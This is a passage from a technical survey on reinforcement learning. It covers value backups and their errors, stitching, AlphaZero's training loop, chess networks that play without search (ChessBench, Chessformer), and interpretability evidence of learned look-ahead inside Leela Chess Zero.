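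To compute the gain, the agent must know the result of a backup before doing it. In *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure*, the agent avoids this problem by choosing memories according to how often it had each experience and how the maze is laid out, and it learns almost as well. Antonov and Dayan object that the gain-based theory assumes the animal already knows its environment. In their version, backups also account for what the animal might learn. If one option is known to pay off 51% of the time and another pays off 50% on average but might be much better, their version gives the uncertain option the higher gain.

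The evidence from brains is more mixed than the theory suggests. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found that people replayed possible paths more before a choice when planning was more useful, as the theory predicts. After feedback, however, they replayed paths they had recently visited less, which looks more like preserving old memories. In *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, replay in four rats was not biased toward either the safe or the dangerous arms of a maze, and nearly all of it happened at the main reward site. Gain and need describe what replay would do if planning were its only function, but it probably has others.

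### Errors in the stored values

Each backup in a table changes one entry, but updating a neural network's estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others, and those estimates are the targets for further updates. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) describes how errors in later states pass backwards from one backup to the next. Taking a maximum makes this worse. If two actions are both worth 5 and the network estimates them at 4 and 6, the backup uses the 6.

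The errors can grow without limit when an agent combines function approximation and bootstrapping with off-policy data, meaning data that doesn't match the behavior whose value the agent is estimating. Researchers call this combination the *deadly triad*. Van Hasselt and colleagues give an example with two states and no rewards, so both values should be 0. The agent has a single weight w, and estimates the first state at w and the second at 2w. If each state is equally likely to come next, whatever the current state, the average next estimate is 1.5w. With a discount of 0.99, the target for both states is 1.485w.

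An update to the first state raises its estimate from w towards 1.485w. This also raises the estimate for the second state, and therefore the target. An update to the second state pulls 2w down. If a fraction d₁ of the updates go to the first state and d₂ to the second, the average change in w is proportional to

$$d_1(1.485-1)w+2d_2(1.485-2)w=(0.485\,d_1-1.03\,d_2)\,w$$

If the agent updates each state as often as it occurs, w shrinks to 0. But w grows forever if more than about 68% of the updates go to the first state, even though the rewards and transitions are all correct.

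Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that, for linear estimates of a policy's value, replaying whole episodes uniformly is stable, while querying a learned model from replayed states can diverge. They also warn that non-uniform replay can be less stable. The orderings that save so many updates in a table may therefore make a network's learning less stable. SimPLe was still stable enough to learn well.

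### Long horizons

Even when training is stable, small errors can add up over a long task. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether more data would fix this. They trained simulated robots on fixed datasets of up to a billion transitions, a thousand times the usual size. The four difficult tasks were rearranging many cubes, solving two button puzzles, and steering a humanoid body through a giant maze. None of four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely with the cubes. A network 35 times larger was not enough either.

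To isolate the cause, Park and colleagues built a combination lock, a row of H states with two actions in each. The right action moves the agent one state forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the end. They trained ordinary DQN, which bootstraps after one step, and a version that bootstraps after 64, with H ranging from 256 to 4,096. Both networks matched their own training targets about equally well, but the one-step network's values were much further from the true ones. Its errors grew with distance from the goal, and its performance fell faster as the lock got longer. Changing the learning rate or the size of the network helped little.

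Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, show why a network can match its targets and still be wrong. Let $e_t$ be the amount by which the estimate at step t differs from its one-step target, and $\epsilon_t$ the amount by which it differs from the true value. On a fixed path with no discount, the true value at each step is the reward plus the true value at the next step. Subtracting this from the estimates gives $e_t=\epsilon_t-\epsilon_{t+1}$, and since the value at the end is known exactly,

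$$\epsilon_t=\sum_{\tau=t}^{H-1}e_\tau$$

The error at the start is the sum of the mismatches at each step. If these are random and independent, the sum grows with the square root of the horizon. A typical mismatch of 0.1 per step then adds up to an error of about 6.4 over 4,096 steps, compared with about 410 if the mismatches all have the same sign.

In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the error of one-step learning rose a thousandfold between H = 512 and H = 4,096. The individual mismatches must have grown, perhaps because a million updates were not enough to carry information about the goal back through the longer lock. If their size had stayed fixed, the eightfold increase in the horizon could have raised the error at most eightfold, even with every mismatch in the same direction.

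Bootstrapping less often shortens the chain. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* estimates that if each backup spans h moves, the factor by which errors accumulate falls from 1/(1−γ) to 1/(1−γ^h). For ten moves and a discount of 0.99, the factor falls from 100 to about 10. In Park and colleagues' robot tasks, multi-step returns greatly improved several results. In the cube tasks, splitting the policy into choosing subgoals and reaching them mattered more. The split helped even in pure imitation learning, which doesn't bootstrap, so bootstrapping was not the only problem.

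Multi-step returns depend on what the agent actually did, so a mistake in the data lowers the values of the good actions before it. When Xu and colleagues put a few wrong actions into the combination-lock data, the 64-step method failed. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that learning from segments of fixed length can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even with unlimited data. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) therefore keeps the one-step backup and uses the observed rewards only as a lower bound, penalizing the network for valuing a state below the return the recorded actions achieved from it.

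Xu and colleagues' method, HQL, instead extends a target through a recorded action only if the network's score for that action is at least as high as its score for the best of several alternatives. On six sets of simulated robot tasks, HQL succeeded 74% of the time after further practice, compared with 62% for Long-Horizon Q-Learning and 49% for 8-step returns. Yet 77% of its targets were still one-step targets, none went beyond six steps, and the average was about 1.3 steps, so a shorter chain can hardly explain the whole improvement. Xu and colleagues attribute it to choosing the right targets to extend.

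### Joining separate trips

Suppose that on Monday the delivery robot goes from the lobby into the lift, comes back out and leaves its parcel in the mailroom. On Tuesday it starts in the lift, rides up and delivers the parcel to the upstairs office. It has never gone from the lobby to the office. If it learns from final outcomes, entering the lift from the lobby is worth 1.62, because that is what Monday's trip earned, and the robot will prefer the mailroom. If it learns by backups, Tuesday's trip makes the lift worth 9, so entering it from the lobby is worth 8.1. The robot has found a route it never took, as a search would have.

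Researchers call this *stitching*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts backups with Decision Transformer, a network that learns to imitate recorded sequences of actions and may fail if no single recording contains the whole route. But the robot can join its two trips only because both pass through exactly the same state, and in most realistic tasks no two trips share a state.

*Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki et al., 2025) tested whether stitching still works with neural networks. Agents carried boxes around a 6 × 6 grid. In training, the boxes always had to go from one quarter of the grid to a neighboring quarter. In the test, they had to go to the diagonally opposite quarter, which an agent can do by joining two familiar trips. With one box, DQN was almost perfect, while two methods that learn from outcomes without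 bootstrapping did much worse than in training. With more boxes, DQN got steadily worse, and with four it never succeeded. One reason was that the agent sometimes carried a box diagonally too soon, which created an arrangement of boxes it had never seen.

A second task had no unfamiliar arrangements. The agents learned to move two boxes while a third was already in place, and then had to move all three. Most of the methods without bootstrapping also did well on this task, and the exception probably failed because it explored badly. Using a larger network made more difference than using bootstrapping.

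Backups therefore join separate trips, as expected from the theory, and this helped in the diagonal task. When a network estimates the values, though, joining trips depends on the network generalizing sensibly to states that only resemble familiar ones, and other training methods can also achieve some of that.

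## AlphaZero and chess without search

AlphaZero normally plays with a tree search, but its network can also choose moves alone. The drop in playing strength without the search roughly shows how much of the search's benefit the network has not learned to reproduce.

### The training loop

AlphaZero's network takes in a position and has two outputs, called heads. The policy head gives each legal move a probability p. The value head gives a number v, the expected result of the game, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and 1 a win. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started with random weights and repeated three steps:

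1. Search: run MCTS from the current position, using the network as a guide, and count how often the search tries each move.
2. Play: choose a move according to those counts, and continue in the same way for both sides until the game ends.
3. Train: adjust the weights so that p moves towards the visit counts and v towards the result of the game.

The search in step 1 is a series of simulations. Each one starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to p/(1+N), where p is the probability the network gives the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it, so U favors moves with a high probability and moves that have been tried less often. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the search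 includes this value in the average for every move on the path.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 80% and move B 20%, but the positions after A turn out to be worth 0 and those after B 0.5. Let the bonus be p/(1+N) times the square root of the number of simulations so far. The search then spends four of its first ten simulations on A, but only about 15 of its first hundred. Training pulls the network's probabilities towards 15% for A and 85% for B, and the next search of a similar position starts with B.

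The training step minimizes the loss

$$l=(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where z is the final result, π_a is the share of visits that went to move a, and the last term keeps the weights θ small. The value head therefore learns from final outcomes, not from bootstrapped targets.

AlphaZero does bootstrap in its search, which scores unfinished lines of play with the network's own value estimates. The policy targets therefore depend on earlier estimates, even though the value targets do not. The search averages values where a Bellman backup takes the maximum, but the difference shrinks as visits concentrate on the best move.

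Both players search in these games, so v estimates how well a *searching* player would do from a position. A network that plays without search may do worse than its value head predicts.

Most of the computation in training AlphaZero goes into search. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate games and only 64, of a newer type, to train the network.

### Search as the improvement step

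AlphaZero is a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero's training as policy iteration. The search is the improvement step, because it usually selects much stronger moves than the network's own probabilities do. Playing games with the search is the evaluation step, because the results show how good the improved policy is. The network then learns to predict both the search's move choices and the games' winners, and the next round starts from the updated network. Unlike policy iteration in the corridor, which covered every cell, AlphaGo Zero searches only from positions that come up in its games.

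AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move and played 4.9 million games in its first three days of training. At roughly 200 moves a game, that is about 1.6 trillion simulations before the finished program played its first match.

Exact policy iteration never makes a policy worse. AlphaGo Zero had no such guarantee because its network only approximated what the search found. It therefore used a new network to generate games only if that network won at least 55% of its games against the best earlier one. AlphaZero did not use this test and updated a single network continually, apparently without harm. In 100 games against the chess program Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

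Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber of University College London independently developed the same loop, called expert iteration. Their paper, *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, first appeared after the AlphaGo Zero team had submitted its own paper but before the journal published it. The two methods differed mainly in their value estimates. Anthony's team lacked the computation to generate enough games between searching players, so they used the results of games that the network played without search. AlphaGo Zero had about 100,000 times as much computation for training, so it could use games played with search.

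### How much of a search the weights retain

Before running the full loop, Anthony, Tian and Barber tested the storage step separately. They used Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The teacher was a plain tree search with no network. It ran 10,000 simulations per move and finished each one with random moves. The student was a network trained on about 400,000 of the teacher's decisions. Without search, the student won 87 of 162 games against the teacher, so the weights had retained practically all of the teacher's strength.

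A network trained to predict how the search divided its visits among moves played better than one trained to predict only the move the search chose. The two predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the first was about 50 points stronger on the Elo rating scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Visit counts show which moves were nearly as good as the best one, so the network can give up accuracy where mistakes do little harm.

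The student network had matched the plain search, but using its probabilities to guide the simulations produced a much stronger search, which won 97% of games against the old one. Doubling the old search's simulations gave a win rate of only 56%. The network was therefore weaker than its teacher again, as happens in every round of expert iteration. Later networks comfortably beat the searching players from earlier rounds, but each still had a stronger search to learn from.

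The gap was very large in Go. With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185 in 2017, while its network alone reached 3,055. If we take the scale literally, the network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Yet the network's rating was close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, an earlier program that searched with 176 graphics processors and had beaten the European champion in 2015. Silver and colleagues had trained a network that could nearly match AlphaGo Fan without search, but could not replace the search used to train it.

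### ChessBench

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) measured storage in chess with a fixed teacher, the engine Stockfish 16, and a much larger network. Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in every position. Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds on each move and estimated the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion values and would have taken a single process 8,864 days. Ruoss and colleagues released the dataset as ChessBench.

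They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with 270 million parameters. Given a position and one move, it predicts which of 128 ranges Stockfish's estimate falls into. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and picks the move with the highest predicted value. The program acts greedily on stored Q-values and never computes the position that a move leads to.

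The network played in a tournament against AlphaZero, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero. AlphaZero and Leela also took part with only one head of their network, and no tree search:

| Player | How it chooses a move | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy head | Highest probability | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value head | Best position after one move | 1992 | 82.0% |
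| AlphaZero, full | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy head | Highest probability | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value head | Best position after one move | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, full | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| ChessBench network | Highest stored Q | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, the teacher | 50 ms of search on each move | 2711 | 99.8% |

The ChessBench network finished 412 points below its teacher, so by the Elo formula it should score about 8% against the teacher. Leela's value head should score about 7% against Leela with 400 simulations. A network without search can therefore be a very strong player and still lose heavily to the same network with a fairly small search. Stockfish reached 2935, higher than its rating as the teacher, when given about the same total time for one ordinary search of the position.

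A large part of the gain from search comes from looking one move ahead. Switching from the policy head to the value head raised AlphaZero by 215 points, out of the 693 it gained from full search. Leela gained 126 out of 566. The value head is a different output with its own training target, so looking one move ahead may not account for all of these gains.

The comparison between programs has other weaknesses. AlphaZero's network has only 27.6 million parameters, about a tenth as many as the ChessBench network. AlphaZero and Leela receive the history of the game, while the ChessBench network receives only the current position, so it can't detect when a move will repeat a position for the third time, which is a draw. The safest comparisons are between the ChessBench networks. Their rating rose from 2025 points with 9 million parameters to 2259 with 136 million, but doubling the size again added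 only 40 points.

Memorization can't explain these results. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so memorizing the answers to all of them would account for at most 1.33 of the network's 95.4 percentage points. In ordinary test games, 14.7% of positions also appeared in training, but most of these were from the opening. Nearly every game soon reaches a position the network has never seen, and it has to choose good moves from there.

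Ruoss and colleagues also report that the network reached a rating of 2895 in blitz (fast chess) against humans on Lichess. This rating isn't comparable to the tournament ratings, because Elo only measures a player relative to others in the same pool, and humans and bots on Lichess seldom play each other. Against bots, the same network was rated 2299, which Ruoss and colleagues used to set the scale for the tournament. The 2895 rating therefore doesn't show that the network is stronger than its teacher, which was rated 2711 in the tournament.

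Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the network also does better against humans than against bots because humans often resign lost positions, while bots play on, and because bots may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the word "grandmaster" for such networks because nobody has tested them in slow games.

Games against bots that don't resign lost positions expose a weakness in the stored values. Stockfish's estimates counted every forced win as 100%, so a win in three moves looked the same as a win in five. The network sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing any, much as the agent in the corridor walked back and forth. Discounting would have made the faster win worth more. Ruoss and colleagues instead brought back a little search at the end of won games. When the network rated its top five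 moves above 99%, the program consulted Stockfish. If Stockfish agreed that all five were winning, the program played the one Stockfish preferred.

### Better networks for playing without search

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a smaller network, of 191 million parameters. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit of input and learns which squares are related in each kind of position. For example, opposite corners of the board are far apart, but a bishop can move between them. The network learned from games that Leela played against itself, searching 600 positions per move.

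Chessformer reached a rating of 2374 ± 37 when it chose the move with the highest probability, and 2466 ± 36 when it chose by value. Monroe and colleagues set the rating scale by fixing the 270-million-parameter ChessBench network at 2299. Chessformer's policy head used 7.6 billion operations per move, compared with 427 billion for the ChessBench network.

Some of this progress is smaller than it looks. Leela's older network had already reached 2418 by value in the ChessBench tournament, though the two tournaments had different players, so we can compare them only roughly. On the same rough comparison, Chessformer's value head is now about level with AlphaZero at 400 simulations. But programs that search have improved too. When Monroe and colleagues put Chessformer inside Leela's search, Leela rated more than 100 points higher than with an earlier network. Versions of Leela with Chessformer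 networks also won several online tournaments that included Stockfish.

The policy heads of Leela and Chessformer learn to reproduce the visit counts of a search. Miłosz and colleagues argue that this is the wrong target for a network that will play without search, because visit counts are only a noisy guide to the move that gives such a network the best chance of winning. Suppose a sacrifice wins only if the next five moves are all exactly right. A player with search who finds each move 99% of the time wins 95% of the time, so the search's visit counts would favor the sacrifice. A network without search that finds each move 80% of the time wins only 33% of the time, and would do better with a quiet move that wins 60% of the time.

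The training positions are also wrong for teaching a network to play without search, because they come from games between players that search. Without search, the network makes different mistakes and reaches positions that rarely occur in those games.

Miłosz and colleagues therefore took the trained Chessformer network and improved it through self-play with no search at all. After each move a, which leads from position s to position s′, they computed

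$$A(s,a)=\big(1-\bar v(s')\big)-v(s)$$

Here v runs from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, and $\bar v$ comes from a slowly updated copy of the network. It is the opponent's turn in s′, so 1 − $\bar v(s')$ is the value for the player who has just moved. If that player's value is 0.6 before the move and the opponent's is 0.3 after it, A is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, and training makes the move more likely. The value head learns from the same one-step estimate, here 0.7, or from the actual result if the move ends the game. Learning from such estimates is called bootstrapping, whereas AlphaZero learns from final results.

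Self-play of this kind easily narrows a policy too much. In one version without a safeguard, a single sequence of four opening moves ended up with 99.9% of the probability. Miłosz and colleagues prevented this with a penalty that grows as the network assigns less probability to moves that the original network rated as promising. In some versions, they also made the choice of moves less random once the result of a game seemed settled.

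After 2,000 training steps, they compared the new networks with the original, which has a rating of 2374:

| Training | Puzzles solved | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Chessformer) | 93.9% | 0 |
| Self-play with the penalty, fixed randomness | 94.7% | +16.6 ± 8.3 |
| Self-play with the penalty, adaptive randomness | 94.9% | +11.7 ± 8.3 |
| Self-play with a bonus for random choices, adaptive randomness | 94.9% | −5.8 ± 8.3 |
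| Imitating puzzle solutions | 96.8% | −258.0 ± 9.1 |

The gain in playing strength is small. In 1,000 games against the original, the highest-rated version won 361, drew 318 and lost 321. Miłosz and colleagues warn that they picked the best of many versions, which probably exaggerates its advantage. If networks played so much worse without search mainly because they were trained to imitate one, we might expect a better training target to recover more than 17 points of a gap of several hundred. However, the training was short, and the method can't easily find moves that the original network had dismissed. It corrected none of the 390 mistakes where the original gave the right move a probability below 5%, but about 41% of those where that probability was above 30%.

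As the last row of the table shows, training directly on puzzle solutions produced the best puzzle solver and by far the worst player. Puzzle scores are therefore a poor measure of how much of a search's playing strength a network has retained. Similarly, the ChessBench transformer nearly matched AlphaZero with search on puzzles (95.4% against 95.6%) but finished 171 points below it in the tournament.

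Bootstrapping from a one-step backup improved a strong network without search results to imitate, but the network had already learned its policy and values from games played with search. Miłosz and colleagues did not test whether the same method could have reached 2374 from random weights.

### Storing the values that a search finds

Visit counts have another weakness when the search is small. In *Combining Q-Learning and Search with Amortized Value Estimates* (Hamrick, Bapst and colleagues, 2019), an agent has to walk along a tightrope of 11 states. There are 100 actions in each state, and in one version 95 of them end the walk. If the agent can run only 10 simulations and doesn't know which actions are safe, nine or ten of the actions it tries will probably end the walk. An agent that learns from visit counts then becomes more likely to try those actions again, even though the search has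 just shown that they are bad.

Hamrick and colleagues' method, SAVE, stores the Q-values from the search instead. The search starts from the network's estimates and counts each of them as one visit:

$$Q_{\text{search}}(s,a)=\frac{Q_\theta(s,a)+\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}R_i(s,a)}{N}$$

Here Q_θ is the stored estimate, and the R_i are the returns from the N − 1 times the search tried the action. If the stored estimate is 0.5 and one simulation shows that the action ends the walk with zero return, the new estimate is 0.25. Training moves the network towards the new values and also applies ordinary Q-learning to the agent's real experience. A bad action's estimated value therefore falls when the search tries it, even if the agent never takes it.

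On the tightrope task, SAVE learned much more reliably than an agent modeled on AlphaZero when the search was small, though both solved it with enough simulations. This fits Efroni and colleagues' earlier finding that an agent may need to store the values from a search as well as its choice of move. ChessBench is weaker evidence for storing values. Small networks that learned the value of every move solved 83.3% of puzzles, while those that learned only the best move solved 65.7%. But learning the value of every move also gave the first group about 29 times as many training examples, and most of the advantage disappeared when Ruoss and colleagues gave both groups the same number.

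### Trading search for training

Jones (2021) measured how much search training can replace by training many AlphaZero-style agents to play Hex and testing each with different amounts of search. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the search needed to play at the same strength by a factor of about fifteen, until the search had shrunk to a single position and only the network was left.

At this rate, replacing a search of 400 positions with the network alone would take about 160 times as much training compute (10^(log 400 / log 15)). Nobody has shown that the Hex rate applies to chess, but the figure may explain why the networks in the ChessBench tournament lost so much strength without search.

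Jones explains the trade-off between training and search by pointing out that a search only has to solve the position on the board, while training has to prepare for every position that might come up. Extra training therefore saves compute overall only if the agent plays enough moves. Suppose training takes T compute and searching for each move takes S. Ten times the training uses an extra 9T and saves 14/15 of S on every move, so it breaks even after about 9.6 × T/S moves, when the agent with less training would have used 9.6T on search. A program that will play billions of games should therefore rely more on its weights and less on search than one built for a single match.

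Later research has mainly studied training. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that AlphaZero agents also improve predictably with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago. If the same rule holds for chess and Go, a network up to 100 times larger would have made AlphaZero play better after the same amount of training. But a larger network needs more computation at every step of a search, which matters when each move has a time limit. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that in Jones's experiments, the rating rose with the logarithm of training compute at the same rate on every board size. Each further gain in rating therefore takes many times more training than the one before.

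Even at the end of Jones's trade, where the program does no explicit search during play, it still runs a network for every move, which can take substantial computation. Ruoss and colleagues tested whether the network's depth matters by training networks with the same number of parameters arranged in different numbers of layers. The networks solved 54.7% of puzzles with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16, and 79.5% with 32. Ruoss and colleagues don't explain why the 4-layer network did worst, but they suggest that a deeper network may be able to carry out more steps of something like a search as information passes through its layers. Since the shallow networks had just as many parameters, the benefit of depth suggests that the strong networks compute part of their answer during play. Researchers who looked inside one of Leela's networks have found evidence that its computation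 includes future moves.

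## Look-ahead inside Leela Chess Zero

In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, part of their 2019 paper on learned optimizers, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues predicted that if anyone could train a plain DQN agent to play chess well, the agent would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search inside its network. That would make it a mesa-optimizer. Their reason is the one Jones later gave, that a search only has to solve the position on the board. A footnote limits the prediction to agents with reasonable computational constraints, presumably because an agent with unlimited memory could store an answer for every position.

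Leela Chess Zero's network plays strongly without any search around it, so researchers can look for a search within it. Unlike a DQN agent, which learns from Bellman backups, it learned to reproduce the results of searches by an earlier Leela network. This training could make internal look-ahead more likely, because the targets already contain the results of looking ahead. But Leela normally plays with a hand-written search, which could make internal look-ahead less likely, since Hubinger and colleagues expected such a search to reduce the need for a learned one. Finding look-ahead in Leela would show that a chess network's weights can hold such a computation, but not that Q-learning would produce it.

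### Traces of future moves

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies a Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. For each of the 64 squares, the network stores a list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which copy information between squares. The network scores a move using only the final activations of the squares the piece leaves and lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves in the activations of the squares those moves involve.

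In one puzzle, White can win only by moving a knight to g6, where a pawn has to capture it. On the third move, counting both players' moves, a white rook moves to h4 and gives checkmate. If the network looks ahead, its activations on h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move, even though the knight never goes there.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept those that Leela solved but a smaller, weaker version did not, because simple rules of thumb were probably not enough to solve them. They also kept only puzzles with a predictable best line, so that they would know which future moves to look for. This left 22,500 puzzles. The first two moves land on the same square in 83% of these, compared with 47% before the selection, usually because the player sacrifices a piece. The effects below are weaker in the other 17%.

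The first experiment used *activation patching*. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a corrupted copy with one small change, such as an extra pawn, that made the winning move a bad one. They looked for changes that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but barely affected the weaker network's. They ran Leela on the copy and saved its activations, then ran it on the original puzzle with the activations of one square in one layer replaced by the saved ones. If this made Leela less likely to choose the right move, the square held information that Leela needed.

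They measured the effect as a drop in log odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle from patching any of the 61 squares that were neither corrupted nor the landing square of the first or third move. These largest effects averaged 0.55, enough to take 50% down to 37%.

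The important square is the corrupted square in early layers, the third move's landing square in middle layers, and the first move's landing square in late layers. This suggests that information about the future move reaches the present one partway through the network.

To find the route, Jenner and colleagues patched one attention head at a time. Head 12 in layer 12, or L12H12, mattered far more than any other. An attention head has 4,096 entries, one for each pair of squares, which control how much information passes between them. In L12H12, the researchers zeroed only the entry that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect.

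Other heads follow the moves of a particular type of piece. Jenner and colleagues found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads could help work out what the rook would attack from its new square. In puzzles whose solutions continue beyond the third move, the researchers blocked the information leaving that move's destination square through the heads for the piece that moved there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

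The third experiment, *probing*, tested whether the activations reveal what the third move is. A probe is a small model that researchers train to read information out of a network. This one guesses the third move's landing square t₃ from the first move's landing square t₁:

$$\Pr(t_3=y\mid t_1)\;\propto\;\exp\big(h_y^{\top}U^{\top}V\,h_{t_1}\big)$$

Here h_y is the vector of activations on square y, and the probe learns the matrices U and V. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe trained on a Leela network with random weights was right only 15% of the time, so the probe wasn't just solving the puzzles itself. The patching and attention experiments indicate that the network uses this information, which probing alone can't show.

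### Longer lines and alternative lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to later moves in the same network. The landing square of the fifth move (the player's own third move) affected the network's choice in most types of puzzle. The landing square of the seventh move had a small effect, and a probe for it did only slightly better than on a random network, so the seventh move seems to be near the limit of what the network represents.

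L12H12 also carries information back from the fifth move and, in some puzzles, from the seventh. The effect is strongest when a player moves to a square, the opponent captures there, and the player's next move goes to a different square. This is roughly true whether the three moves are the first to third or the third to fifth, although some types of puzzle are exceptions. We would expect a general procedure to reuse one mechanism at different points in a line like this. However, L12H12 matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, matters more in the rest.

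Search compares several lines of play, while looking ahead can follow just one. To test whether Leela compares lines, Cruz looked for puzzles in which it gave two different first moves a probability of at least 30% each and was confident about how each line would continue. Only about 600 of 4 million puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the landing square of the *third* move in one line often made the *first* move of the other line more likely.

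Cruz concludes that the network considers both lines. But the same result would appear if the network scored each line in isolation. The probabilities of all moves must add up to one, so lowering the score of one line makes the other more likely.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measures more directly how much the computations for different moves interact. It splits the computation of a newer Leela network, BT4, into many small *features*, often ones a chess player can recognize, such as one that is active on squares an opposing rook defends. For each candidate move, the paper identifies the features that most affect the move's probability and calls them the move's reasoning pathway.

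The top 100 features for each of the network's two highest-ranked moves overlapped by 7.05% on average, or about 13 shared features, compared with 0.17% for features picked at random. Overlap here is the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both sets. In positions where the network ranked one move clearly above the other, the overlap was only 1.63%. There, removing a feature changed later features in the same move's pathway by 67.1% on average, but changed those in the other move's pathway by only 1.8%.

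The network therefore works on its candidate moves in parallel and mostly separately. A search could do this by scoring each branch by itself and then picking the best. A large collection of learned patterns, each of which raises the score of one move, could also do it. The network's design also makes this separation more likely, because each move's final score depends on only two squares.

### Correct moves that the last layers reject

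If the network does look ahead, it doesn't always act on the result. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) tested the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. To find which move it would choose if it stopped after each layer, they switched off the later layers and passed the activations straight to the policy head. Play improves quickly up to layer 5, levels off until about layer 10, and then improves sharply. The rating is 351 at the input, 993 after layer 5, 1117 after layer 11, 1670 after layer 13, and 2268 after the last layer.

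In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in some earlier layer but not at the end. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. Among puzzles chosen by nearly the same rules as in the 2024 study, they found 8,648 forgotten ones and 23,601 that the network solved. In 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution ends in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

A layer can favor the right move for a bad reason, such as favoring captures in general. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The landing square of the third move again had an unusually large effect, and a probe identified it up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. They also took 2,068 puzzles in which they had found look-ahead by patching and the correct move was still the favorite just before the last layer. When they cut the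 one important entry in L12H12, the correct move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with only 9.8% when they cut all the head's other entries. Look-ahead may be necessary more often than this, because information can take other routes through the network. Still, the test doesn't show that every forgotten solution came from look-ahead.

The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. To see why, Sandmann and colleagues used king safety and threat measures from an old version of Stockfish to score the moves each layer prefers. Early and middle layers favor attack, while late layers increasingly favor safety.

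They then tested whether this preference causes the mistakes by *steering* the network, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations. Steering it in layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 new solutions and 129 new failures. Steering in random directions helped much less.

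This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the mistakes. It is weaker evidence that steering uncovers solutions the network had already found, because with the same change the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Aggressive moves are correct more often in puzzles than in ordinary games, so a more aggressive network would solve more puzzles anyway.

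When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the training targets do not explain the forgetting. The network was probably never trained on these positions and instead played cautiously, which works well in ordinary games.

A small amount of search outside the network would often have been enough to correct the mistake. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value head rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose. A real one-step search compares every legal move, so it might sometimes pick a third move instead. But Leela did solve more puzzles in the ChessBench tournament when it chose moves by value in this way.

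The value head does not recognize the win until the correct move is on the board:

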